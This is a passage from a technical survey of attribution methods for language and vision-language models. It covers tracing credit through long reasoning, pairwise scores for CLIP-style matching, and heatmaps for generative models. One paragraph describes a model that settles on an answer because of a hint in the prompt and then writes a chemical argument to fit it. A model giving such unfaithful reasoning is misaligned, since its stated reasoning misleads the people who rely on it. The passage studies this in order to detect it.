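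The longer the model's reasoning, the larger the share of attribution it receives. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied AttnLRP to answers by Qwen-3 8B on a task that requires finding several facts in a long text. The model's own reasoning received about 80% of the attribution, and over 90% when the reasoning was longer. The share of key prompt tokens that ranked in the top 10% of prompt tokens fell from 26% to below 10%. The scores may still be correct as direct effects, since the answer does depend on the reasoning, but a user can't tell from them which part of the prompt mattered.

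Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, carry the credit back by multiplication. Their method, CAGE, attributes every generated token to everything before it, sets negative scores to zero, and scales each token's incoming scores to add up to 1. With these scores in a matrix $A$, the total influence along all paths is

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

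The series ends because each token depends only on earlier ones. Suppose "City" gets 0.6 of the credit for "San" and "Golden Gate" gets 0.4, while "San" gets 0.8 of the credit for "Francisco" and "Golden Gate" gets 0.2 directly. Then "City" gets 0.8 · 0.6 = 0.48 of the total credit for "Francisco", and "Golden Gate" gets 0.2 + 0.8 · 0.4 = 0.52.

This gives "City" nearly half the credit, although it did not make the model favour "Francisco" over "Diego". The multiplication assumes that a token's influence on later tokens comes from whatever made the model write it. Errors also compound. If each step sends 90% of the credit to the right place, only about 59% is still correctly assigned after five steps.

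Dropping negative scores causes a different error. If a sentence in the model's working gets 3 from one part of the prompt and −2 from another, the first part gets all the credit and the second is ignored. But keeping negative scores can make the values grow quickly, since a score of 3 at each of five steps multiplies to 243. Walker and Ewetz tried relaxing these constraints and got substantially worse results.

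In tests on sentences, with five underlying attribution methods and models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, CAGE improved all 80 deletion scores in the main comparisons. The average improvement was 11% for retrieval and multi-step questions and 16% for mathematics, though some gains were tiny (0.185 to 0.184 in one case).

CAGE needs a separate attribution for every generated sentence or token, whereas Pan and colleagues' FlashTrace attributes a whole passage at once. A token's value vector is the same whichever later token attends to it, so FlashTrace adds up the attention weights from all the target tokens and multiplies the vector by the total. It scores each source by how much shorter the passage's summed vector would be without that source's contribution. It then makes the reasoning tokens the new target, weighted by the scores they received, and repeats the calculation. For a target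 of 5,000 tokens, FlashTrace took under 20 seconds, while the fastest competing method took more than 38 minutes.

The shortcut makes FlashTrace somewhat less accurate. On multi-step questions, it had a deletion score of 0.128, where lower is better, compared with 0.116 for an exhaustive version that traced every token separately. One reason could be cancellation, because a source that adds 1 to one target vector and −1 to another contributes nothing to the sum. FlashTrace also normally repeats the calculation only once, so if 90% of the credit goes to the reasoning both times, only 19% reaches the prompt.

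*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this recursion by explaining the log-probability of the whole stored response, including the reasoning. It runs the model twice, once with the original prompt and once with the chosen prompt tokens replaced by an end-of-text token. The backward pass then uses the slope between the two runs instead of the slope at one point. For $\min(x, 1)$ going from 0 to 2, that slope is 1/2, which gives the input a score of 1 where Gradient×Input gave 0. For a product, the method multiplies each factor's change by the other factor's average over the two runs. The scores can be positive or negative, and they add up exactly to the measured difference in log-probability between the runs.

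This rule for products has the same weakness as AttnLRP's: the scores for $x_1 x_2 x_3$ depend on which multiplication the program does first.

On Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace had the best deletion score on 10 of 13 tasks, but it did worse than FlashTrace when a question asked for eight items at once (0.429 against 0.352). Liang and colleagues' figures also complicate Pan and colleagues' account of AttnLRP, because they show that a single backward pass can sometimes find the right part of the prompt despite long reasoning. On a task that requires following a chain of variable assignments, Pan and colleagues report that AttnLRP recovered 21% of the relevant tokens. With the same model and the same 10% budget, Liang and colleagues report 83% for AttnLRP and 72% for FlashTrace. Liang and colleagues explained only the answer tokens and ranked only tokens from the body of the passage, so differences in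 procedure may account for the gap.

### HETA and second derivatives

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, argue against using slopes to attribute generated text because slopes miss effects in flat regions. Their example is $f = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 2)$ at (0, 0). The gradient there is zero, and Integrated Gradients (IG) from the baseline (−1, −1) also gives zero because the function is flat along the entire path. Yet raising $x_1$ to 2.1 changes the output to 0.1.

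HETA adds second derivatives, which measure how quickly the slope itself changes. The score of token $i$ for the target token $T$ is

$$\text{Attr}_i = M_i \left( \beta S_i + \gamma I_i \right)$$

- $M_i$ is a form of attention rollout that also counts the size of the value vectors. It adds up to 1 over all tokens.
- $S_i$ is the size of the second derivatives of the target's log-probability with respect to the token's embedding. The full matrix of these derivatives, the Hessian, is too large to compute, so the method estimates this quantity by multiplying the matrix by random vectors.
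- $I_i$ is the change in the distribution over next tokens when the token is masked, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

Pramanik and colleagues set $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to 0.5. No term can be negative, so HETA can't identify evidence against the target.

The flat example does not support HETA, because HETA would also give zero there. The second derivative of ReLU at (0, 0) is zero too, and masking an input that is already zero changes nothing. A smooth version of ReLU, $\log(1 + e^z)$, has a slope of 0.119 and a second derivative of 0.105 at $z = -2$, and the two shrink together further into the flat region. Second derivatives help where the slope is zero but the function curves, as $x^2$ does at 0. IG's answer is also defensible, because the output is 0 at both the baseline and the input, so there is no difference to explain.

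HETA's reported results are strong, but its lead varies by test. On texts with distracting sentences inserted between related words, HETA scored 10.3 with GPT-J 6B on the Soft-NC test, and the next-best method scored 2.05. Soft-NC removes more or less of each token depending on its attribution score, so the earlier objection to such tests applies. On ABPC the lead was much smaller, at 0.65 against 0.58.

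Another measure, DSA, subtracts the attribution on an irrelevant passage from the attribution on the words that contain the answer. The attributions add up to 1, so under this definition a method like HETA can't score above 1, but the paper reports scores of 4.25 to 5.10.

The most direct evidence is an experiment that replaced the internal contributions of highly ranked tokens and measured the drop in the target's log-probability. The drop had a rank correlation of 0.78 with HETA's scores, compared with 0.49 for attention rollout and 0.41 for gradients. It is less clear how much of HETA's advantage comes from second derivatives. Without the KL term, second derivatives gave the least stable scores and matched the labelled evidence worst (0.68, compared with 0.82 for the KL term without them and 0.89 for both). But replacing them with squared gradients lowered a deletion score from 0.61 to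 0.52, so they do seem to add something in combination.

Pramanik and colleagues acknowledge that HETA needs a lot of time and memory. They report that it took 455 seconds to process 1,000 texts of 512 tokens on one A100 processor, and used 53 gigabytes of memory at 1,024 tokens. A faster version, which approximates the Hessian and splits long texts into overlapping windows, cut the time for texts of 2,048 tokens from 1,230 to 580 seconds and lowered the deletion score from 0.58 to 0.55.

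These times look too short. Masking every token in 1,000 texts of 512 tokens takes 512,000 forward passes. Finishing in 455 seconds would require over 1,100 passes a second, not counting the work for second derivatives. By a rough calculation, that is about ten times what an A100 could manage with a model of this size, even if it reused all unchanged computation. The paper also reports the same 455 seconds for texts twice as long. For an answer of several tokens, HETA adds up the scores for each answer token, so the computation grows with the answer's length, and the method still doesn't trace attribution back through the generated text.

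### Suppressing tokens and sampling contexts

Masking can also work without derivatives. *AtMan* (2023) suppresses attention to one token at a time and records the change in the target score. Suppressing a token completely amounts to leaving it out, so the attention it received shifts to other tokens, as in the earlier example of "plot" and "dull". Skipping the backward pass saves memory, but the method needs a forward pass for each token.

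Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, reduce the number of runs. They fade tokens gradually by masking attention scores, and treat the target as a smooth function of how far each token has faded. They then compute higher derivatives of this function in random directions and combine them to estimate what removing each token completely would do. For an error of about $\varepsilon$, the number of runs grows as

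$$\frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon}$$

and doesn't depend on the length of the prompt. They prove that no method with the same kind of access can do better by more than a constant factor. Each run costs more than an ordinary one, and the guarantee requires the higher derivatives to shrink quickly, a property they call stability. Their measurements on Llama-3.2-1B were consistent with it, but they tested the method only on a small retrieval task. It also estimates leave-one-out scores, so it gives nothing to two passages that back each other up.

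Sampling methods handle such backups better because they remove several parts at once. *ContextCite* splits the context into sources, such as sentences, and runs the model on many random subsets. As *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) explains, it then fits a small linear model:

$$\log \frac{p}{1 - p} \approx b + \sum_j w_j m_j$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the original response, $m_j$ is 1 if source $j$ is present and 0 if not, and the weight $w_j$ is the source's attribution. The fit uses LASSO, which pushes most weights to zero. The fit works with fewer runs than sources if the response depends on only a few sources.

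If either of two sentences is enough to raise the left-hand side from 0 to 1, the best linear fit over all four combinations, without LASSO's penalty, gives each sentence a weight of 0.5. It gives the same weights when both sentences are needed to raise it, as do Shapley values.

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to the steps of a model's reasoning. The method estimates how much each step raises the log-probability of later ones, and the number of forward passes it needs is proportional to the number of steps. On five datasets and four reasoning models, it had better perturbation curves than the alternatives.

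### Memory and fused attention kernels

Long texts also make attention matrices too large to keep. With 10,000 tokens, a model with 32 layers of 32 heads has about 100 billion attention weights, or about 205 gigabytes at two bytes each. Most current models therefore use fused kernels such as FlashAttention, which never store the matrix. *Speed Always Wins* (2025) describes how FlashAttention processes queries and keys in small blocks, keeps running totals for the softmax, and recomputes the weights during the backward pass.

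Methods that read the attention weights directly, such as rollout, can't use these kernels unchanged, but relevance methods often can. CP-LRP needs only the gradient for the values, so a program can treat the queries and keys as constants before calling the kernel. AttnLRP halves the gradient at each of the two products, which is equivalent to multiplying the kernel's gradient for the values by 1/2 and those for the queries and keys by 1/4. GIM is harder to implement with these kernels because its backward pass uses a softmax with a different temperature.

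DeltaTrace needs attention weights from two runs at once, and rebuilds both sets block by block. Its extra memory grows linearly with text length, though its computation still grows quadratically. In a comparison on 16 examples, DeltaTrace's peak memory was 18.8 gigabytes and FlashTrace's was 21.5, with similar running times.

### Thousands of reasoning tokens

All these methods keep the generated text fixed. If a model makes an arithmetic error and corrects it two sentences later, removing the error while keeping the correction shows little about what the model would have written without the error. *Thought Anchors* (2025) therefore lets the model continue writing. It compares final answers across 100 continuations that start either from a given sentence or from one with a different meaning. It also suppresses attention to one sentence and measures the effect on each later one. Both tests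 and an analysis of attention patterns suggest that a few sentences have an outsized influence on the rest.

*Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* uses IG and similarly finds that only a small fraction of a long trace contributes meaningfully to the answer. Given IG's record on transformers, a low score is weak evidence that a passage had no effect, so the agreement with the continuation experiments matters more than the IG result alone.

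Agent conversations, which run over many turns, raise the same problem on a larger scale. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces each turn back through its own context. On the TauBench benchmark, this raised the share of original sources found from 18% to 87% with attention scores, and from 40% to 77% with a text-retrieval score that doesn't look inside the model. Tracing through the turns helps, but if a method can do this well without looking inside the model, the test mostly measures plausibility.

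Even a perfectly faithful attribution map wouldn't show that the written reasoning is faithful. Suppose a prompt contains the remark "I think the answer is B", and the model writes a chemical argument that ends "so the answer is B". An attribution of the final "B" may correctly give most of the credit to that last sentence. The model may still have settled on B because of the remark and written the argument to fit. Tracing the credit back to the prompt might reveal the remark, but it wouldn't establish whether the argument led to the answer, as it appears to. Testing that requires removing the remark or changing a step of the argument, then letting the model answer again.

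The text may also leave out things the model has computed. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to predict which reasoning steps matter for the answer. The classifiers that used the model's activations did better than those that used the tokens, and could identify important steps before the model had written the later steps.

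## How are models that match or fuse images and text attributed?

The methods described so far give each word or patch a separate score. These scores are not enough to explain a model that rates how well a caption fits an image, because a patch showing a dog raises the rating only if something in the caption matches it.

Models combine images and text in two main ways. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, uses separate encoders to turn an image and a text into one vector each, and compares the two vectors only at the end. Developers use it to search and classify images and as a component of larger models. Other models let words and image regions attend to each other inside the network. One example is LXMERT, which answers questions about photographs.

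### Why matching models need scores for pairs

CLIP's target score is the dot product of its two vectors after scaling each to length 1. Consider a much simpler model that skips the scaling and just adds up one vector per patch and one per word. For patches $p_1, p_2$ and words $w_1, w_2$, the score is

$$(p_1 + p_2) \cdot (w_1 + w_2) = p_1 \cdot w_1 + p_1 \cdot w_2 + p_2 \cdot w_1 + p_2 \cdot w_2$$

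Every term belongs to a pair. Suppose a patch showing a dog has the vector (1, 0) and one showing a car has (0, 1), while the words "dog" and "car" have the same two vectors. The score is 2. Now swap the vectors of the two words, as in a model that has learned them the wrong way round:

| | Correct model | Words swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Dog patch with "dog" | 1 | 0 |
| Dog patch with "car" | 0 | 1 |
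| Car patch with "dog" | 0 | 1 |
| Car patch with "car" | 1 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out score of each patch and word | 1 | 1 |
| Total similarity | 2 | 2 |

Gradient×Input also gives 1 to each of the four features in both models. A heatmap would shade the two patches equally and would not show that the second model confuses dogs with cars.

With the caption held fixed, Integrated Gradients (IG) can divide the similarity between an image and its caption among the image patches, but it can't show which word each patch matched. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026), which uses pairwise scores to predict where people look, therefore goes slightly too far in describing IG as not applicable to models that match images and text.

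### BiLRP

Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, extended LRP to pairs. In their method, BiLRP, relevance belongs to a pair of neurons, one from each input's run through the network. If neurons $k$ and $k'$ share a relevance of $R_{kk'}$, the pair $j, j'$ one layer below receives

$$R_{jj'} = \sum_{k,\,k'} \frac{z_{jk}}{\sum_i z_{ik}} \cdot \frac{z_{j'k'}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'k'}} \cdot R_{kk'}$$

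Here $z_{jk}$ is what neuron $j$ contributes to neuron $k$: its activation times the weight between them, with positive weights strengthened by a factor of $1 + \gamma$, much as in the gamma rule. Storing a score for every pair of neurons would be impractical, but the rule has a separate fraction for each input. A program can therefore run ordinary LRP once for each number $\phi_m$ in the output vector, on both inputs, and combine the results:

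$$\text{BiLRP}(x, x') = \sum_m \text{LRP}(\phi_m, x) \otimes \text{LRP}(\phi_m, x')$$

The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying every score for one input by every score for the other. In a ReLU network without biases, the pair scores add up to the similarity.

The number of LRP passes grows with the length of the output vector. Eberle and colleagues compared photographs of 128 by 128 pixels using VGG-16, an older image classifier whose last feature layer outputs 8,192 numbers for images of that size. Explaining one pair of images would take 16,384 passes. They reduced this to 200 passes by randomly projecting the vector onto 100 dimensions.

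Eberle and colleagues tested BiLRP against known answers by writing a program that counts matching digits in two sequences of six, then training a small network to copy it almost perfectly. BiLRP with a $\gamma$ of 0.09 came closest to the true matches. With a $\gamma$ of 0, which amounts to using Gradient×Input in place of LRP, it added some spurious negative pairs. The test relies on their reasoning that two systems with identical outputs should have identical explanations. LRP doesn't guarantee this property, called implementation invariance, so success on this network is only modest evidence about others. Real similarity models also have no list of true matches to use for choosing $\gamma$.

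On real images, BiLRP revealed unexpected reasons for high similarity. In VGG-16, part of the similarity between neighbouring video frames of a footballer taking a corner kick came from the stationary corner flag rather than the moving player. In pairs of faces, the last feature layer matched little besides the eyes or nose, while a middle layer matched much more of the face. The researchers suspected that the last layer had discarded too much, so they trained classifiers on both layers to check. On one face dataset, accuracy was 0.62 with the middle layer and 0.19 with the last. On old astronomical illustrations, where the last layer's matches were also narrower, accuracy fell only from 0.98 with the middle layer to 0.96 with the last.

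VGG-16 has no attention layers. The survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) reports that researchers have since applied BiLRP to paired text encoders.

### Integrated Jacobians for CLIP

Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*, extended IG in a similar way. They start from a difference of differences. For an image $a$, a caption $b$, a black image $r_a$ and a caption of padding tokens $r_b$, it is

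$$f(a, b) - f(r_a, b) - f(a, r_b) + f(r_a, r_b)$$

This removes whatever the image contributes with an empty caption and whatever the caption contributes with an empty image. Because the encoders are separate, the remainder splits exactly into pairs:

$$A_{ij} = (a - r_a)_i \left( \sum_k J^a_{ki} J^b_{kj} \right) (b - r_b)_j$$

Here $J^a_{ki}$ is the average slope of the image vector's $k$-th number with respect to feature $i$, along the straight line from the baseline to the input. $J^b$ is the same quantity for the caption. Adding the entries for one patch and one token gives a single score for that pair.

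The pair scores add up to the similarity only if the three terms with baselines are close to zero, which CLIP doesn't guarantee. If the similarity were 0.30 and the terms with baselines were 0.18, 0.17 and 0.20, the pair scores would add up to 0.15, half of the similarity.

The researchers used 50 steps per path. With 512 numbers in the output vector, as in common versions of CLIP, this requires 25,600 gradients for each encoder, though a program can compute them in batches. To reduce the computation, they attributed the score to the second-last hidden layer instead of the pixels and words. As they acknowledge, the vectors in that layer already contain information from other positions, so a score for the "dog" position may partly belong to other words.

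They compared their method with other pairwise methods on OpenAI's CLIP, using photographs from COCO, a dataset with captions and outlined objects. In the removal tests, they deleted or inserted image patches and left the caption unchanged. The last column shows how often the patch with the highest score for an object's name lay on that object.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Top patch on object |
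|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Jacobians | 16.3 | 24.4 | 79% |
| Interaction-CAM | 21.0 | 20.5 | 55% |
| InteractionLIME | 20.3 | 20.6 | 35% |
| Multiplying patch and word embeddings | 24.0 | 16.2 | 21% |
| Random order | 20.5 | 20.5 | – |

Only integrated Jacobians clearly beat a random order on images. Interaction-CAM uses the same formula with a single step and zero baselines, so the difference must come from the path and the baselines. On captions, InteractionLIME, which fits a simple model to masked inputs, did about as well as integrated Jacobians on this CLIP model and better on another.

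Another test avoids the strange inputs that deletion creates. Moeller and colleagues replaced one object in a caption with a plausible wrong one, so the text still read naturally. On COCO, the similarity between image and caption fell in 95% of cases, and so did the attribution between the object's name and its place in the image. On a second dataset, whose captions came from templates, similarity fell in 89% of cases and attribution in 74%.

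When a photograph and its caption contained two objects, the attribution score between a name and its own object was positive 97% of the time, while the score between a name and the other object was negative 66% of the time. Mismatches therefore often lower the similarity score CLIP gives a caption. About half of the cases where the method found little connection between a name and its object were scenes such as bathrooms or baseball fields, whose objects usually appear together.

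### Interactions from masked inputs

Other methods treat the encoders as black boxes. FIxLIP, which Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) present in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, masks random sets of patches and words and fits a model with a term for each feature and each pair. If $M$ is the set left visible, the fitted similarity is

$$\hat{\nu}(M) = e_0 + \sum_{i \in M} e_i + \sum_{\{i,j\} \subseteq M} e_{ij}$$

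The pair terms distinguish two cases that have the same ordinary Shapley values. For $\max(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 1), the fit gives each input 1 and the pair −1. For the product $x_1 x_2$, it gives each input 0 and the pair 1.

Each feature stays visible with probability $p$, independently of the others. Setting $p$ to 0.7 keeps most of the input visible, which avoids images and captions too sparse to recognise. Independence also lets a program encode 2,048 masked images and 1,024 masked captions separately, then compare every image with every caption, which yields about two million similarities from 3,072 encoder runs. This was about five times faster than sampling images and captions together. Large inputs still have too many pairs (25,425 for 196 patches and 30 tokens), so FIxLIP may keep only the 72 features with the strongest individual effects.

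In one test, researchers combined four photographs into one image and wrote a caption naming one to four of the objects in it. They measured what share of the total attribution had the right sign, positive where a word matched the patch and negative elsewhere. Grad-ECLIP (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a gradient method that produces one heatmap per caption.

| Method | 1 object | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
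|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Shapley values | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Integrated Jacobians | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP ($p$ = 0.7) | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

A random baseline scores 0.25. The methods in the first two rows don't score pairs, so they were very unlikely to pass with four objects. Their decline confirms the argument from the dot product and doesn't show a fault in either method.

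Integrated Jacobians beat FIxLIP when the caption named several objects, but did much worse when the researchers removed or restored patches and words together. Baniecki and colleagues think this is because integrated Jacobians leave out the effects of single features and of pairs within the image or within the caption. The difference of differences removes single-feature effects on purpose, which is reasonable for finding which parts of the image and caption match, but works poorly for predicting the similarity of a half-masked input.

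In one example, a caption mentioned a doll hanging between two parking meters. FIxLIP's strongest pair was the word "doll" and an image patch that read "dollar". Separate heatmaps for the image and caption might have highlighted both without showing that they were connected.

Methods that mask words run into trouble because tokenisers can split a word into meaningless fragments. A medical version of CLIP splits "saddle embolus", a type of blood clot, into "sad", "dle", "embol" and "us", and hiding one fragment leaves nonsense. In *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing*, Rymarski, Rempała and colleagues (2026) therefore group tokens by grammar before running FIxLIP. On short captions, the area between the insertion and deletion curves rose from 0.73 to 0.79, a small gain given how much results varied between images. On long captions, ungrouped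 tokens did slightly better. The researchers suggest that the ungrouped version may be tracking the model's scattered response to adverbs and background noise. If the model does respond to these, the ungrouped explanation is more faithful, and grouping mainly makes the result easier to read.

*The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, by Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), turns any single-feature method into a pairwise one by measuring how the score of feature $i$ changes when feature $j$ is masked, averaged over the other features. Unlike in the methods above, the effect of $j$ on $i$ can differ from the effect of $i$ on $j$. For example, when the method is applied to Gradient×Input for $f = x_1 + x_1 x_2^2$ at (1, 1), $x_2$ adds 1 to the score of $x_1$, while $x_1$ adds 2 to the score of $x_2$. The scores sum to 4, although the output is 2, because the method exactly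 decomposes the attribution, including its errors, rather than the model's output.

### Relevance maps for cross-attention

BiLRP and integrated Jacobians need separate encoders so that the score splits into one factor for the image and one for the text. LXMERT's score doesn't split this way, because each word's vector depends on the image from the first cross-attention layer onward.

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, adapted their earlier method for a single type of input to such models. The new method keeps four tables. $R^{tt}$ and $R^{ii}$ record how much each text token has drawn from other text tokens, and each image region from other regions. $R^{ti}$ records what text tokens have drawn from the image, and $R^{it}$ what regions have drawn from the text. The method updates the tables from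 the first layer to the last:

1. Start with the identity matrix for $R^{tt}$ and $R^{ii}$, since each token contains only itself, and with zeros for the other two.
2. In each attention layer, multiply the attention weights $A$ by the gradient of the target score with respect to them, set negative products to zero, and average over the heads: $\bar{A} = \text{mean}_h (\nabla A \odot A)^+$.
3. When text attends to text, add $\bar{A} R^{tt}$ to $R^{tt}$ and $\bar{A} R^{ti}$ to $R^{ti}$. If "dog" has drawn 0.6 from a region and the class token draws 0.5 from "dog", the class token's entry for that region rises by 0.3.
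4. Before cross-attention, rebalance $R^{tt}$ and $R^{ii}$, because the gradients make everything added to the identity very small. Subtract the identity, scale each row to add up to 1, and add the identity back. Call the results $\bar{R}^{tt}$ and $\bar{R}^{ii}$.
5. When text attends to the image, add $(\bar{R}^{tt})^\top \bar{A} \bar{R}^{ii}$ to $R^{ti}$, and add $\bar{A} R^{it}$ to $R^{tt}$, since the regions may already carry information from the text.
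6. After the last layer, take the class token's row in $R^{tt}$ as the scores for the words and its row in $R^{ti}$ as the scores for the regions.

The same rules apply with the roles reversed when the image attends to the text. The transpose in step 5 credits a word with the regions attended to by other tokens that carry that word's information. VisualBERT, which joins words and regions into one sequence, needs only one table and the first rule of step 3.

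Chefer and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 visual questions. They removed regions or words in order of relevance and measured the area under LXMERT's accuracy curve:

| Method | Regions, least relevant first (higher is better) | Regions, most relevant first (lower is better) | Words, least relevant first (higher is better) | Words, most relevant first (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
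| 2021 method | 63.2 | 51.1 | 48.7 | 21.6 |
| Earlier method, adapted | 61.5 | 52.8 | 48.2 | 21.7 |
| Raw attention | 61.3 | 54.2 | 38.3 | 32.6 |
| Attention rollout | 58.6 | 57.2 | 32.1 | 39.3 |

The gaps for image regions are small, partly because LXMERT can often answer from the question alone, so accuracy stays well above zero even without the image. The details of step 5 matter little here, since dropping the two rebalanced tables from the rule made the first column slightly worse (62.2) and the second slightly better (50.6).

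They matter more for DETR, an object detector that gives each detected object its own token, which attends to the image. Chefer and colleagues turned each token's row of relevance into an outline of the object. Average precision was 13.1 with the full method, 11.5 without the rebalanced tables, 7.2 with the earlier method and 0.1 with rollout. To get usable results, the researchers counted an outline as correct at an overlap of 0.2 instead of the usual 0.5, and left out small objects. The test also measures plausibility, since a detector may rely on an object's surroundings.

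### Why the method dropped LRP

The earlier method multiplied the gradient by an LRP relevance, whereas step 2 multiplies it by the attention weight. LRP required special code for every layer, and adding it back changed each of the four LXMERT results by less than one point, mostly for the worse.

Unlike LRP, the simpler formula has no step that ties the size of the scores to the target logit, so a region's score of 0.4 doesn't measure how much of the logit that region contributed. The gradient in step 2 also passes through each later normalisation layer without the repairs described earlier.

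Both versions discard negative products, which is a serious loss for visual questions. Wang and Wang (2025) give an example in *MultiSHAP*, where a model is shown a photograph of a white dog and a brown dog and asked "Are both dogs white?" The model correctly answers "No", which the brown dog supports and the white dog counts against. The 2021 method can give the white dog a score of zero, the same as an irrelevant patch of grass.

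MultiSHAP keeps the sign of the interaction between an image patch and a word. It hides the patch and the word separately and together, computes the same difference of differences as above, and averages it over random sets of other visible features. Since it needs only the model's outputs, it works for CLIP and for models with cross-attention. With 49 patches per image, it took 70 seconds per example on a laptop.

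Its negative scores need careful interpretation, however, because Wang and Wang describe the target as the logit of the predicted answer, but their formula uses the logit of the correct answer. When the model wrongly answered "orange" to a question about a white bottle top, they blamed the error on positive interactions with colourful objects nearby. If the target was "white", those interactions supported the correct answer.

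### What a single heatmap can show

Grad-ECLIP and similar methods remain popular because their heatmaps take about a second to compute and are easy to read. Zhao and colleagues designed Grad-ECLIP for CLIP because attention maps, including those from the 2021 method, worked poorly on that model. Softmax in CLIP concentrates attention on very few patches, so Grad-ECLIP replaces it with a looser weighting and combines that weighting with the value vectors and their gradients.

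For CLIP, such a heatmap shows which regions raise the image's similarity to the caption as a whole. Running the method again with "dog" and then "frisbee" gives one map per word, but each map explains the image's similarity to that word alone. In the full caption, the vector for "dog" also depends on the words before it, and the dog in the image may add less to the similarity once the frisbee has raised it.

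A map for one word can also highlight related objects, such as a different animal from the one named in the prompt. Bilgiç and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Hallucinations*, attribute this to shared meaning in the text embeddings and edit the prompt's vector before computing the map. The new map may locate the object better. But if the original vector matched both animals, the original map was the faithful one, and the new map explains a different query from the user's.

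With cross-attention, the class token's row likewise merges all the words. For the question "What colour is the dog's collar?", a bright patch on the collar doesn't show whether "dog" or "collar" made that patch relevant. The table $R^{ti}$ has a row for each word, but it records what the word's vector drew from the image, not how much the word and an image region together contributed to the answer. One also can't directly compare a word's brightness with a region's. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for models that generate text.

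## What goes wrong in vision-language models that generate text?

Most vision-language models now generate text, unlike CLIP, which returns a similarity score, and LXMERT, which picks an answer from a fixed list. Nearly all of these generative models have the same design. An image encoder, usually a vision transformer, turns the patches of an image into vectors. A projector, often a two-layer network, converts these vectors to the size of the language model's embeddings. The language model processes the resulting vectors, called *visual tokens*, in one sequence with the words of the prompt and generates its reply token by token.

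LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, resizes every image to 336 by 336 pixels and divides it into a 24 by 24 grid of patches, each 14 by 14 pixels. This produces 576 visual tokens, one per patch. A heatmap for a word in the reply usually shows one score per visual token, drawn over the patch the token came from. The heatmap is accurate only if each token still describes its original patch.

### How visual tokens lose their location

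The encoder's attention layers mix information between patches. By the last layer, the token for a patch of grass may carry information about the dog standing on it. A high score for that token can then be correct, even though the heatmap highlights the grass instead of the dog. Methods that attribute to pixels avoid this error, either by continuing the backward pass through the projector and the encoder or by altering the image and rerunning the whole model.

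Some models also merge patches. Qwen2-VL combines each two-by-two block of patches into one token, so one score covers 28 by 28 pixels, and a distant traffic light gets the same score as the sky around it.

InternVL models cut large images into tiles of 448 by 448 pixels, encode each tile separately, and add a small copy of the whole image. An object that crosses a tile border is split between tiles. Most objects also appear twice, once in the tiles and once in the small copy. If either appearance is enough to recognise the object, removing the tokens for one changes the output little, so leave-one-out can score both near zero. Blanking the object's pixels before the model cuts the image removes both appearances at once.

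### Words the model could have guessed

A model that has written "a plate with a knife and a" will probably continue with "fork" whatever the image shows, so the image contributes little to that word. But most programs rescale each heatmap so that its brightest point is 1, which makes tiny scores look as bright as scores that reflect real evidence.

The earlier text can also change the pattern of the map. While processing the word "plate", the model gathers information from the patches that show the plate. When it later predicts "fork", it may attend to the word "plate", and a gradient or relevance map then assigns some of the credit for "fork" to those patches through that word.

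Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, describe the same problem in class activation mapping (CAM), a simpler method. CAM takes the language model's vector $F_j$ for each visual token $j$ and multiplies it by the output weights $w_i$ of the explained word:

$$A_{ij} = \left[ F_j \cdot w_i \right]^+$$

The plus sign means negative values become zero. The result is the logit the word would get if the model had to predict the next word from that visual token. In Qwen2-VL-2B, the CAM map for "fork" also highlighted much of the plate, and the maps for "with" and the full stop were brighter than those for objects. In random pairs of words, more closely related words tended to have more similar maps, but the correlation was weak (−0.16 between relatedness and the distance between maps, and −0.36 for the most closely related pairs).

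The earlier words can't cause this overlap in CAM maps, although Li and colleagues attribute it to interference from them. When the image comes first in a model that processes tokens from left to right, the visual tokens' vectors don't depend on later text, so the CAM map for "fork" is the same whether or not the model has written "plate". The overlap more likely arises because the two words have similar output weights, or because the visual tokens encode a laid table in general. If the vectors come from the last layer, no later token uses them. CAM therefore shows what the visual tokens encode, and only a removal test can show whether the model used it.

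### Subtracting the maps of earlier words

Li and colleagues' correction, the Token Activation Map (TAM), starts from the CAM maps and subtracts what a word's map has in common with those of earlier words:

1. Measure how relevant each earlier word $k$ is to the explained word $i$, using the same product as CAM but with the vector of the earlier word. Call this $r_{ik}$, and set it to zero if the two words are identical.
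2. Average the earlier words' maps, weighted by relevance: $E_i = \sum_k r_{ik} A_k / \sum_k r_{ik}$.
3. Find the multiple $s$ of this average that fits the explained word's map best, by minimising $\sum_j (A_{ij} - s E_{ij})^2$.
4. Subtract $s E_i$, smooth the result and set negative values to zero.

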